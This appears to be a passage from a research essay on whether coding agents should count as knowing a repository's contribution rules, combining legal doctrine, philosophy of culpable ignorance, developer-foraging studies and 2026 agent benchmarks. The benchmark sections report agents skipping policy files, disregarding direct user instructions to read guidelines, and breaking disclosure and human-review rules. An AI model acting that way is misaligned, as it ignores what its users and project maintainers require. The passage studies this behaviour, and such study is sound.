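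Reddit's current lawsuit against Anthropic, filed in June 2025, may test these ideas. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots collected users' posts to train Claude, in breach of Reddit's user agreement. McCarthy, in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models*, found no evidence in the complaint that Anthropic had actual or constructive knowledge of the agreement. Reddit might argue that the bots knew or should have known the terms and that their knowledge counts as Anthropic's, but McCarthy considered this unprecedented in California. *Cairo* comes close, although the judge there relied on repeated visits, not on anything the robots had taken in. Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's post, had to search the page for "user agreement" to find the link.

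In March 2026 a federal judge, Trina Thompson, nevertheless wrote that the court "finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound" by the agreement. But she was deciding whether federal copyright law displaced Reddit's state-law claims, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains. She held that it did not and sent the case back to state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that her finding rests on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer. It is therefore poor evidence that courts will treat companies as knowing whatever their bots could have read.

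### Ready access

In all these disputes the courts asked what the company knew. They can often avoid asking what a program knows, because the law has other ways to give effect to its actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes a model law, adopted by 49 US states, that covers programs acting "without review or action by an individual". It suggests that a purchase by such a program can be valid.

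Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, took the question about programs seriously. They asked when a program knows something and when its principal should count as knowing it too. Chopra, in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out the answer from their later book. A program knows a proposition if and only if it meets four conditions:

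- The proposition is true.
- The program has ready access to the information.
- The program can use the information to do its job.
- The program gained access to the information by a reliable process, and not by a fluke.

The idea behind ready access comes from the philosopher Andy Clark. If a passer-by asks whether you know the time, you might say "yes" while reaching for your phone. The answer sounds natural because you can get the time so easily, even though it isn't in your head. In the same way, Amazon's website knows a customer's address if the address is correct, the software stored it properly, and the site can retrieve it from a database and use it to deliver books. Chopra would hesitate to say the site knows the address if finding it required an intractable computation. Access can be more or less ready both physically and computationally, and Chopra allows for stricter and looser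 standards on each.

If all five of the payments library's rules are in force and the agent could follow each one given its text, the first, third and fourth conditions are easy to meet, because a normal copy of a repository is reliable. Whether the agent should be held to have known a particular rule then depends on whether it had ready access to that rule.

If the harness has loaded AGENTS.md, the rule about running all the tests is already in the context window, and access can't be any readier than that. The agent can find the disclosure rule in CONTRIBUTING.md with one file read, much as a person glances at a phone. The warning against editing the generated file is even easier to reach, because it is at the top of a file the agent has already opened. An agent that reads only the lines around the bug would therefore count as knowing the warning without having seen it. The agent also has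 ready access to the rule against the banned import, since it can read the configuration file or run the linter.

The logging ban is harder. It's on the same disk as everything else, but how much computation it takes to find depends on how the agent looks for it. Reading the whole library looks like the kind of search that Chopra wanted to exclude. Searching for "account number" takes a moment and might turn up the comment. Chopra and White's condition doesn't specify which of the two searches to consider.

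This difficulty doesn't show in the phone example because the passer-by asks the question and everyone knows that a phone shows the time. The logging ban answers a question that comes up when an agent is about to log a payment record, but not when it is correcting a date. So whether access is ready seems to depend on the question, and the analysis needs something like inquiry notice to say when the agent should have asked it.

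The disclosure rule has a second difficulty. Chopra also writes that claims about knowledge concern dispositions as well as capacities. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could plainly open the relevant policy file, but unaided they did so in only 3.5% of runs. If someone looked at their phone only about one time in thirty when asked for the time, we wouldn't think they knew it. If dispositions matter, an agent that never opens contribution guides knows less than one that usually does, and would have a better excuse for breaking the rules in them. That is a reason not to judge an agent only by what it knows, and its failure to look must count against it too.

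Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise a broader doubt in *Operational Agency*. They read Chopra and White's book as concerned with sophisticated but predictable tools, such as a shopping website, whereas a current agent may plan its own steps and depart from its instructions. Programmers decide in advance when a shopping website will look up an address in its database, but a coding agent chooses which files to open, so "could have looked it up" applies to far more information.

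### Putting a number on it

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, replaces "ready" with a measurement. The paper is about companies, and its premise is that a fact someone can find in milliseconds should be easier to hold against a company than one that would take archivists a month. Each method of finding a fact gets a score:

score = [1 / (1 + T/τ)] × (1 − ε)

T is the expected time the method takes, although Perrier also allows it to measure other resources. τ is a reference time suited to the context, and a method that takes exactly that long loses half its score. ε is the chance that the method gives the wrong answer. The company's score for a fact is the highest that any available method achieves. The company has constructive knowledge of the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which Perrier would set according to the stakes and the legal standard. It has actual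 knowledge only if it has run the method.

We can try this on the payments library with invented numbers. Let τ be 60 seconds and the threshold 0.5. An agent takes 15 seconds to open CONTRIBUTING.md and find the disclosure rule, with a 5% chance of missing or misreading it. The time factor is 1 / (1 + 15/60), or 0.8, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.76.

| Rule and method | Time | Error | Score | Counts as known? |
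|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule: open CONTRIBUTING.md | 15 s | 0.05 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Logging ban: read the library file by file | 600 s | 0.40 | 0.05 | No |
| Logging ban: run one text search | 2 s | 0.30 | 0.68 | Yes |

If the agent could only read file by file, it would not count as knowing the logging ban. Because it can also search the text, and only the best method counts, it does count as knowing the ban, even though the comment is in the same place and the agent has learned nothing new.

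Perrier combines separate errors for retrieving the information, generating an answer from it and checking the result. If the text search misses the comment 20% of the time and the agent misjudges what it finds 12.5% of the time, the combined error is 1 − (0.8 × 0.875), or 0.3. This assumes the two failures are independent. They may not be, since a vaguely worded comment is both harder to find and easier to misread. Perrier recommends measuring the joint error in such cases.

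The two seconds in the table cover running the search, but not thinking of it. Whoever calculates the score already knows that the library bans account numbers in logs and can pick the search that finds this rule, but the agent can't. If the agent needs twelve searches, at two seconds each, to hit on the right words, the score for the same error falls to exactly 0.5, and a thirteenth search takes it below the threshold. A dozen tries may be plenty if the agent has just written a line that logs payment data, but if it's only fixing a date, it has no obvious place to start.

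Perrier's examples avoid this problem because each company already knows what question to ask. An energy company checks daily whether its trading bids correlate with a competitor's, and a manufacturer monitors whether its medical devices fail too often. The score is a sensible measure of how easily such companies could have found the answer. But someone still has to decide which questions they should have asked, and that is most of the difficulty with scattered project rules.

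The threshold matters as much as the times. If it were 0.7, the disclosure rule would still count as known, with a score of 0.76, but the logging ban would not, because the text search for it scores too low. There is some reason to set the threshold above 0.5, since an instant method that is wrong half the time would just reach it. Perrier also recommends a cautious estimate of the error, based on tests. If 9 out of 30 test searches failed, the measured error would be 0.3, but the simple statistical bound that Perrier gives as an example would raise it to about 0.52 at 95% confidence. The score would then drop to 0.46, and the logging ban would count as unknown even with a threshold of 0.5. With the same failure rate over 100 tests, the score would be 0.56, and the ban would count as known at that threshold. Nobody seems to have run such tests for rules hidden in code comments, so any precise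 score for a real repository would be largely a guess.

A second problem is that better tools can only expand what counts as known. Perrier shows that when a tool lowers the time or error of a method, the best score for a fact goes up or stays the same. This is intentional and often right. When an agent can read the entire library in 30 seconds with a 10% error, the logging ban will score 0.6 without anyone guessing the right words. It's then fair to ask why the agent didn't read everything.

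But time is a poor measure of effort for software that can run in many copies. Fifty agents could divide the library between them and finish in 12 seconds. With the same 40% error as before, the score would be exactly 0.5, so the ban would count as known, even though the total reading would be the same. Measuring effort in tokens or money, which Perrier's definition allows, would fix this.

The score would still treat each fact separately. If a repository has 500 scattered rules and each can be found with a two-second search, the agent counts as knowing all of them. But running all 500 searches would take nearly 17 minutes and score about 0.04 at best. The agent could then be at fault for missing any one rule, even though it could not reasonably have looked for them all.

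It's also unclear which methods count as available. In one of Perrier's examples, a bank has the data and staff to build a modern system for detecting money laundering but keeps its old one to save money. Perrier thinks a regulator could argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of a scheme it missed. That seems fair for a bank whose competitors have all upgraded. A volunteer who uses a harness with its default settings has a better excuse for not installing a code-search tool that would have found the logging ban.

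### Blame for not having looked

Philosophers have instead asked what a person owes to others. Sanford Goldberg (2017), in *Should Have Known*, argues that someone should have known a fact if other people were entitled to expect them to know it, even if nothing in the person's own evidence pointed to it. Some of these expectations come from morality in general, and others come from social roles and practices. Patients, for example, expect a doctor to keep up with research, so a doctor who hasn't opened a journal for years can't plead that nothing in the surgery suggested a change in treatment.

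This supplies part of what Perrier's score lacks. Maintainers can legitimately expect contributors to have read the contribution guide, because reading it is an established practice that benefits contributors. They can hardly expect someone fixing a date to have found a comment in an unrelated module, however fast the search would have been. They might still expect any competent programmer to know that account numbers don't belong in logs. That expectation is based on the danger of logging them, so it would apply even if nobody had written the comment.

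The weak point in Goldberg's test is the word "legitimate". Maintainers may expect more of agents because agents read quickly, and then the standard would rise with the technology after all, only more slowly. Maintainers can also lower the standard. When llama.cpp's maintainers told agents to load the contribution guide only as needed, they gave up some of their right to expect that every agent had read it.

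Someone who should have known something is not necessarily to blame. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates two acts in such cases. In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyesight by giving it too much oxygen, a danger he would have known about if he had read a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read the journal the "benighting act", because it leaves him in the dark, and the treatment that follows the "unwitting" wrongful act. The doctor means well and does what he thinks best when he turns on the oxygen, so if he is to blame, the reason seems to lie in the earlier failure. Smith doubts that the treatment adds to his blame.

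In the payments library, the agent's benighting act would be not opening CONTRIBUTING.md. Its unwitting act, perhaps only minutes later, would be submitting the change without disclosure.

Gideon Rosen (2004), in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, takes this tracing further back. If a person acts wrongly out of ignorance, they are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance, which means they must have culpably failed to do something earlier, such as asking a question or checking a source. But perhaps they didn't realise then that they ought to check, in which case we have to ask whether they were to blame for that ignorance too, and so on. The chain stops only at a moment when the person knew they were doing wrong and did it anyway. Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that there was such a moment, and so rarely confident that anyone is to blame.

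George Sher (2009) rejects the starting point in *Who Knew?*. He describes a mother, Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a few minutes, but a dispute at the school absorbs her for hours and she forgets about the dog. There may be no earlier point at which she knowingly took a risk, yet most people would hold her responsible. Sher argues that she is responsible because her lapse fell below a standard that applied to her and came from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is. On his view, we don't need to find an earlier choice. Someone sympathetic to Rosen would answer that this is unfair to Alessandra, because she couldn't act on a thought that never occurred to her.

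These arguments work differently for an agent that keeps no memory between sessions. The doctor who fails to read a journal is the same person who later treats the patient, so we can trace a mistake in the treatment back to that failure. With a coding agent, we can trace a mistake within the session only as far back as the user's first message. An agent that was wilfully blind to the contribution guide might supply the kind of moment Rosen is looking for. Usually we will find only that the model never opened the guide, with nothing earlier in the session to explain why.

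We can also look further back, to the people involved before the session started. The model's developer trained it in a way that made it unlikely to open such files. The harness's developer decided which files to load. The user may have seen the maintainers close an earlier pull request for the same reason. Any of them could have known what they were leaving out, and a developer who had read the 3.5% figure and changed nothing would be closer to Rosen's knowing failure than almost any session.

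Sher's account doesn't require memory. The same model runs in every session, with the same tendency to skip contribution guides, and that tendency explains the lapse better than any single event. If a model can have traits in Sher's sense, its failures would be attributable to it even though it remembers none of them. That is a big assumption, since Sher was writing about people, and a tendency left over from training may be no more a part of a model's character than a default setting.

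A user, or an agent with permission, can also add memory by writing a maintainer's correction into an instruction file that the harness loads next time. Once that option exists, failing to save the correction is a benighting act, and later ignorance of the correction can be traced to it.

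## How do human developers find the rules in documentation, and why do they miss them?

Goldberg's test depends on what maintainers can legitimately expect of a contributor, so it makes sense to start with what careful contributors already do. Studies suggest that even good programmers look for information rather haphazardly and stop early.

### Following a scent

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information*, recorded the screens of programmers working on a small drawing program they had never seen. The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed the ten with the most experience of Java, the program's language. Each had 70 minutes to fix three bugs and add two features, and earned $10 for every task they got right. An arithmetic problem interrupted them about every three minutes, as a colleague might in an office.

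The ten developers worked on a program with nine files and 503 lines. They began work on a task 48 times, and 40 of those times they first looked through the code for a word that seemed relevant. On average, 88% of a developer's searches led to nothing that was useful later, and each developer spent about 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code.

Misleading names caused some of this waste. For one bug, half the developers first opened a file called PencilPaint, but the relevant file had the bland name PaintWindow. Another developer spent six minutes looking elsewhere for a name that was in the file he had started from, because he hadn't noticed that his search tool stopped at the end of the file instead of continuing from the top.

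The developers spent only 6% of their time reading documentation, all of it about Java's own components, since the drawing program came with no documentation or comments. So the study doesn't measure how much attention people pay to a project's rules, but it does show how skilled people search when they badly want to find something.

Ko and colleagues explain the behaviour with *information foraging theory*, which Pirolli and Card adapted from biologists' models of how animals look for food. People judge a source by its scent, meaning cues to its contents, such as a title. According to *Information Farming* (2026), people are more willing to explore a source with a strong scent and may abandon one with a weak scent. They also weigh staying where they are against moving elsewhere, and *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) notes that they often misjudge the costs and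 benefits. Professional developers seem to work this way too. *Understanding and Evaluating Developer Behaviour in Programming Tasks* (2024) describes an earlier study in which professionals thought aloud while fixing bugs and voiced far more questions about scent than about hypotheses of how the program worked.

Ko and colleagues say that developers stop gathering information when they believe they have enough to write a solution. This probably explains many missed rules. If a developer fixing the payments library doesn't know how it stores dates, the fix will fail and they will keep looking. If they don't know about the disclosure rule, the fix will still work, and nothing will suggest that they missed anything. CONTRIBUTING.md has almost no scent for a developer thinking about dates. It gains scent when they start thinking about how to submit the change, but by then they may feel that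 the work is done.

### Directives, and what happens to people who miss them

*What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (Monperrus, Eichberg and colleagues, 2012) examines one kind of written rule in detail, the *directives* in the documentation of an *application programming interface* (API). An API is the part of a *library*, a package of reusable code, that other programmers are allowed to use. The paper defines directives as statements that make developers aware of constraints and guidelines on using the API. Directives differ a little from project rules, because they include advice and address people who use a library, not people who change it.

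The researchers took three large Java libraries, whose documentation would fill about 2,800 pages. They searched it for words that tend to signal a directive, such as "must", "never" and "warn", and read samples of the results. They sorted the 4,253 directives they found into 23 kinds, which fall into six groups:

| Group | Kinds | Directives found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a method (a named operation in the library) | 11 | 1,995 | The value supplied must not be null, the marker for "nothing here" |
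| Subclassing (building a new component by extending an existing one) | 7 | 1,129 | The new component should not call the original version of a method |
| State | 2 | 394 | Call one method before another |
| Alternatives | 1 | 393 | In a certain situation, use a different method |
| Synchronisation | 1 | 176 | Several parts of a program cannot safely use this component at once |
| Miscellaneous | 1 | 166 | Anything that fits none of the other groups |

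At least one directive appeared in 66.5% of the comments the researchers analysed. The share across all API documentation is probably lower, because they chose comments that contained the signal words.

The consequences of missing a directive vary widely. A developer who supplies a null value where the documentation forbids it usually gets an error immediately and corrects it. A developer who ignores a synchronisation directive may get an intermittent bug that is hard to trace. In one of the paper's examples, a directive specifies which numbers a method accepts. Code that passes other numbers may work at first, then misbehave if a later version of the library gives those numbers a meaning.

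So developers can safely learn some rules by breaking them, but not others. They can learn the payments library's ban on a certain import this way, provided that someone runs the linter. The warning about the generated file is more like the directive about numbers, since a fix in the wrong place passes the tests and is lost when the file is regenerated.

Developers can't realistically read all the documentation in advance. The reference documentation for one version of Java runs to over three million words, according to Maalej and Robillard (2013). At 250 words a minute, that would take 200 hours to read. They also found obvious information of little value in the documentation of 45.5% of that version's class members (roughly, the individual operations and data fields). A developer who has read enough of these comments will reasonably start to skip them, and will then miss some directives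 too.

Searching for signal words takes less effort, and it works better for some words than others. In the three libraries that Monperrus and colleagues studied, between 79% and 98% of the sampled comments containing "must" held a directive. For words beginning with "warn", the figure was 82% in one library but about 25% in the other two. These percentages measure how often a hit contains a directive, not how many directives the search misses. The search could miss many in a repository, since Zarzycki's census found that most directives in instruction files are plain imperatives without "must" or "never".

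Directives are also easy to miss because of where they are. Monperrus and colleagues note that a directive may appear in the documentation for one part of a library but govern another. The payments library's logging ban has the same problem, because it applies everywhere but appears in only one module.

### Showing the rule where it matters

If people miss directives because the scent is weak, a tool that strengthens it should help. Dekel and Herbsleb (2009) built such a tool, eMoose, which highlights calls to methods whose documentation contains a directive. Developers can then see which calls are worth checking instead of investigating them all.

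In a controlled laboratory study, people who had eMoose fixed bugs in the code they were given more successfully than people who didn't. Dekel and Herbsleb then analysed videos of the sessions in detail and argued that information foraging may explain both what people chose to read and why the tool made a difference.

This is good evidence that some failures to follow documentation come from its layout rather than the reader's laziness, because the directives existed for both groups. But fixing a bug in a short piece of code is an easy case for such a tool, because the person knew there was a problem and the directive presumably bore on it. Someone who has just written a working date fix doesn't know they are about to break a disclosure rule.

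The timing of a prompt also matters. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which developers dismissed 62% of the suggestions an AI assistant made mid-task and were most receptive at natural breaks in their work. For a rule about pull requests, the natural break comes just before the developer submits one.

### Fine print

Making a rule more visible does little for readers who have no use for it. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler used web browsing records to test whether software shoppers read a licence more often when the seller displays it more prominently, and found little effect. The few shoppers who did read the licence were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided, so reading apparently didn't change their decision.

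Very few people read software licences. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A 2009 draft of the paper, which covered 66 companies, counted anyone who spent more than one second on the page as a reader. If the final version did the same, its figures overstate how many people read the licence.

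People report reading online contracts more often than browsing records suggest. In surveys that Bakos and colleagues review, 4% of 92 law students said they generally read these contracts, and 60% of another 147 students said they at least skimmed or read parts of one before agreeing. The second survey used imaginary scenarios, and neither survey measured the same thing as the browsing records. Still, the contrast is a reason to be wary of relying on developers' own reports of whether they read contribution guides.

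McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long it would take an average American to read the privacy policy of every website they visited in a year. The median policy among 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At an estimated 1,462 different websites a year, reading each policy once would take 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day. McDonald and Cranor valued that time at $3,534 per person. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, reports that Cranor, who studies such policies for a living, doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them herself.

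Even skimming takes a lot of time. McDonald and Cranor also asked 212 people to find the answers to five questions in one of six policies, and the median times ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, longer than it should take to read a typical policy straight through. They based their estimate for skimming on only the first, very basic question, which took about six minutes, and the total still came to 154 hours a year. Bakos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about licences. Opening one online takes almost no effort, so the effort of reading and understanding it seems to be what deters people.

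A contributor has less to read than a web user with 1,462 privacy policies. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, which would take a person just over three minutes to read. If contribution guides are similarly short, lack of time is a poor excuse for not reading them when someone sends changes to a handful of projects a year, though a better one when someone fixes one typo in each of a hundred projects.

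Contract law holds people to a duty to read even when they don't read. Bakos and colleagues explain that US law places this duty on buyers who accept standard contracts and treats them as having given "blanket assent" to the reasonable terms, read or unread. *Specht* shows that the seller must first make the terms visible enough. Courts soften the duty by looking at what the terms contain. They can refuse to enforce a clause that would shock an informed buyer, and some replace an obscure clause with what a reasonable consumer would have anticipated.

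A similar limit might work for repositories. It seems fair to hold contributors to a rule about running the tests even if they haven't read it, because any contributor would expect one. But few would expect a project to close every pull request whose title lacks a certain emoji, so a project that wants people to follow such a rule should put it where they can't miss it.

### Guides that insiders don't follow

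A contributor who does read the guide may find that it doesn't match how the project works. In *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019) started with the 100 projects that had the most contributors among active GitHub projects using automated testing services. Of these, 72 had substantial guides, and the researchers could collect activity data for 53. They recorded four weeks of events in each project, such as new pull requests and comments, and compared the pattern of events with what the guide prescribed.

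The researchers concluded that about 68% of the 53 projects diverged significantly from their written process, the same share whose guides told people to contribute through pull requests. In all but one of the 53, people made changes directly to the main version of the code, without a linked pull request. On average, 93% of a project's changes went in this way, and the median was 99%. The researchers relied on references written by developers to link changes to pull requests, so they may have counted some changes as direct that had gone through a pull request.

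Guides in 14 of the 72 projects asked contributors to link related items, such as a pull request and the bug report it answers, but Elazhary and colleagues rarely saw anyone follow this rule. Only 31% of the guides mentioned an automated testing service, although every project used one, and about a quarter gave no instructions on workflow.

Whether a rule that insiders ignore binds a newcomer depends on why the insiders ignore it. Core members can change the main version directly because the project trusts them with permission to do so. Newcomers don't have that permission and usually have to submit a pull request. Elazhary and colleagues acknowledge that a guide may not apply equally to core members and outside contributors. The direct changes they counted are therefore weak evidence that the pull-request rule has lapsed, and a newcomer who cited them as an excuse would be misreading the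 rule.

The linking rule is different because it exists to let people trace changes later, and a core member's changes need tracing as much as anyone else's. If the maintainers rarely link their own work, they can't reasonably blame a newcomer who read the guide, looked at recent pull requests and followed the practice they saw. A newcomer who looked at neither has a weaker defence, because it was only luck that nobody cared about the rule they broke. In both cases it is safer to follow the written rule, which takes one extra line.

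*When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) presents ContribAlign, a tool meant to bring contributing guides closer to practice. It sorts a guide's contents into six categories, such as choosing a task or submitting changes, looks for missing topics, and gathers evidence from the repository to revise the guide. If a program can recover a project's actual practice this way, a coding agent could probably do some of the same work before it submits a change, though this would take more effort than reading one file.

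### Habits, or the cost of reading?

Many people skip the contribution guide, which is a partial defense of an agent that skips it too. Maintainers have always had to deal with contributors who skim, and have mostly responded by correcting them. It might seem unfair to demand more of a volunteer who uses a coding agent than of one who writes code by hand. But the fine-print studies may exaggerate how common skipping is among contributors. Contributors have more to gain from reading than shoppers do, because a maintainer may close a pull request that breaks the rules.

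A standard based on developers' reading habits is also awkward because those habits are changing. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* describes assistants that work through documentation on a developer's behalf, while the developer does little more than approve actions. These agents don't necessarily read what people used to read. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined real development sessions and found that 60.5% of agents' interactions with documentation involved files that exist because of agents. Instruction files made up 35.4%, and agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs, made up 25.1%. The rest involved documentation written mainly for people.

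These figures don't show whether developers themselves now read less. If they do, a standard based on what developers ordinarily read would require agents to read less and less. If developers left the contribution guide to their agents, for example, the agents would no longer have to open it.

It makes more sense to ask which of the reasons people miss rules also apply to an agent. Reading speed mostly doesn't, since an agent can read a 3,000-word guide in seconds, while a person needs twelve minutes, though the guide still takes up some of the agent's context window. The developers in Ko and colleagues' study spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of getting around the code, such as scrolling and clicking, and a coding agent avoids most of that. So human habits are a poor excuse for an agent that misses the disclosure rule in CONTRIBUTING.md or the warning at the top of the generated file,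 which even a person could have checked in a few seconds.

Faster reading doesn't make up for a lack of scent. The developers Ko and colleagues studied searched for the wrong words because they didn't yet know what they were looking for. An agent has the same problem with the logging ban, so human practice is still a fair guide there. We can expect an agent that is about to print a payment record to try a search or two, as a careful developer would.

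## How often do coding agents find and follow a project's rules?

Experiments published in 2026 show that most coding agents don't open a project's contribution guide, though they could do so in seconds, and that agents that have read the rules still break many of them. An agent that breaks a written rule may not have looked for it, may have looked but failed to get the text, or may have read it and not followed it. How common each failure is matters because a duty to search wouldn't stop an agent from ignoring rules it has read.

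### Not looking

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, from 106 simple bugs in 49 repositories that have written rules about AI contributions. In each run, an agent received the repository as it stood before the fix, with later history removed so it couldn't copy the answer. It had to produce commits (saved sets of changes) and a pull-request description, as a real contributor would. For each bug, the researchers checked one rule, which required the agent to refuse the work, disclose AI help, run certain checks or leave a step to a human. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode harness. Stronger models were available by December 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

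Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). That count leaves out 19 bugs whose rule was already in a file that the harness loads. The agents broke the rule in 248 unaided runs, and in 242 of those they had never opened the file. Agents opened the file so rarely that almost every violation was bound to happen without it, whether or not reading it would have helped, so these figures don't prove that not looking causes violations.

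An agent can also follow a project's rules without reading them. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of its unaided runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same harness, did so in 4%. The agents hardly ever read the rules, so reading can't explain the gap, and GPT-5.5 seems to run checks by default.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, told their agents exactly where to find the rules, whereas the agents above had not been told that there were any. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, covers 823 mandatory rules from 12 Python projects, mostly on ordinary matters such as documentation, tests and commit messages. A language model collected the rules from the projects' documentation and wrote a small program for each one, which checks first whether the rule applies to what the agent did and then whether the agent followed it. The researchers had four models fix 500 bugs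 in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, and ran every combination twice, for a total of 8,000 runs.

In half of the runs, the prompt included the web address of the project's guidelines and an instruction to fetch and read them before starting any work. The agents tried to do so in 28.9% of these runs. The rate depended heavily on the model. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.7 Flash tried in 2.8% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 75.6%. The rate also depended on the harness, as GPT-5.6 Luna tried in only 50.0% of runs in mini-SWE-agent.

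These agents have less excuse than the ones Yang and colleagues left unaided. An agent that skips a guide nobody mentioned has failed to take a precaution, but in most runs these agents didn't carry out the user's direct instruction.

### Could training replace looking?

If every project had similar rules, a model could learn them in training and would rarely need to open a guide. Code style partly works this way. Dang and colleagues found that agents followed 84% of the applicable language and framework style rules when given only the web address, and that supplying the text added less than two percentage points. The models have presumably seen enough Python to write it in the usual style.

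Common practice is not a reliable guide to rules that projects settle by choice. The web framework Django requires an issue number in its commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. Django also wants the first line of a commit message in the past tense with a full stop at the end, whereas most projects ask for the imperative and no full stop. An agent that has learned the common practice will get Django's commit messages wrong nearly every time unless it checks the project's rules.

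Dang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 823 rules (1.5%) resemble a rule in another of the projects. They compared the words in each rule, so they would have missed rules that require the same thing in different words, and the real overlap is probably larger. Other evidence also suggests that rules vary widely between projects. Zarzycki found that 36.7% of instruction files with rules on commit messages require a format called Conventional Commits. Among files with rules on code review, 7.0% include an instruction to check style and 7.7% include one not to nitpick about it.

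An agent can guess some rules safely. Always disclosing AI help will rarely cause trouble in a project that doesn't require it, so training could cover the payments library's disclosure rule fairly well. Issue numbers have no safe default, because some projects require them and others forbid them. Training can teach a model that projects have rules about commit messages and where they usually keep them, but the model still has to open the file to find out what a particular project requires.

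### Looking and getting nothing

The agents in SWE-CC tried to fetch the guidelines in 28.9% of runs but got text from them in only 12.6%. Dang and colleagues attribute the failed attempts to limits on how much output the harness passes to the model and to agents' mistakes in handling the web page, such as errors with unusual characters. GPT-5.6 Luna in mini-SWE-agent tried to fetch them in half of its runs and got text in 13.2%.

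This figure probably exaggerates the problem for rules inside the repository, because an agent that opens a local CONTRIBUTING.md doesn't have to download anything or extract text from a web page. In the other half of the runs, the researchers put all of a project's rules in one local file and told the agent to read it. The agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its contents reached the context window. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes using a tool to prepare such a file before any task begins.

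Even local files can reach an agent incomplete. By default, mini-SWE-agent drops the middle of any output over 10,000 characters. The researchers had to exempt the rules file from this limit, which an ordinary user wouldn't have known to do. In the same harness, Kimi K2.5 opened the file in only 42.6% of runs despite the instruction.

*Williamson v. Brown* excused a buyer who had made every reasonable inquiry and still not learned the truth. An agent that gets an error the first time it tries to fetch the rules and moves on shouldn't be excused in the same way, because it could try another way to fetch them or tell the user that it couldn't read them. It has a better excuse if the harness cut a long file and nothing in the output showed that text was missing.

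### Reading without complying

Supplying the rules in one file raised the average share of applicable rules that the agents followed from 55.7% to 64.4% in mini-SWE-agent and from 58.2% to 67.0% in OpenHands. The agents still broke roughly a third of the rules. Their average success rate at fixing bugs fell by less than a percentage point.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of rule. Compliance with rules on commits rose from about 60% to nearly 90%, as one would expect if agents mostly broke them out of ignorance. Compliance with style rules barely changed because the agents already followed most of them. For rules about AI-assisted contributions, compliance was only 27% in mini-SWE-agent and 31% in OpenHands, even with the file. But most of the 18 rules in SWE-CC that involve a human are among the 37 in this group. One such rule requires a person to certify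 that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't truthfully comply with rules like this, so part of the low score is due to the test's set-up.

The checking programs are another source of error. Dang and colleagues label 529 of the 823 as approximate. The one for Django's past-tense rule, for example, looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. The researchers estimate that about 87% of the full set encode their rule correctly, based on two reviewers' verdicts on a sample of 150. On the 294 exact programs alone, the average gain from supplying the rules is nearly 13 points. The nine-point gain may therefore understate how much reading the rules helps, but no set-up reached 71% on the exact programs either.

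Yang and colleagues tested three ways of pointing the agent to the rule. The first added a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy. The second quoted the rule itself in AGENTS.md. In the third, they let the agent finish unaided and, if it had broken the rule, sent one message that named the rule and asked for a correction. The feedback rows below combine the runs that complied unaided with those that complied after the message.

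| Rule | Help given | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | None | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quotation | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the checks | None | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quotation | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
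| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse the work | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quotation | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Leave a step to a human | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these percentages come from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs isn't meaningful. The last rule had only nine or ten runs per agent, and the researchers couldn't estimate the effect of a reminder or quotation on it.

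Yang and colleagues' results show that quoting the rule helped three of the four agents disclose but did not improve checking, which improved only after feedback. The harness had loaded a file with an instruction to run the tests, but the instruction apparently made no difference to whether the agents ran them. Their summary is more favorable than these results, crediting reminders, quotation and feedback with improving both disclosure and checking.

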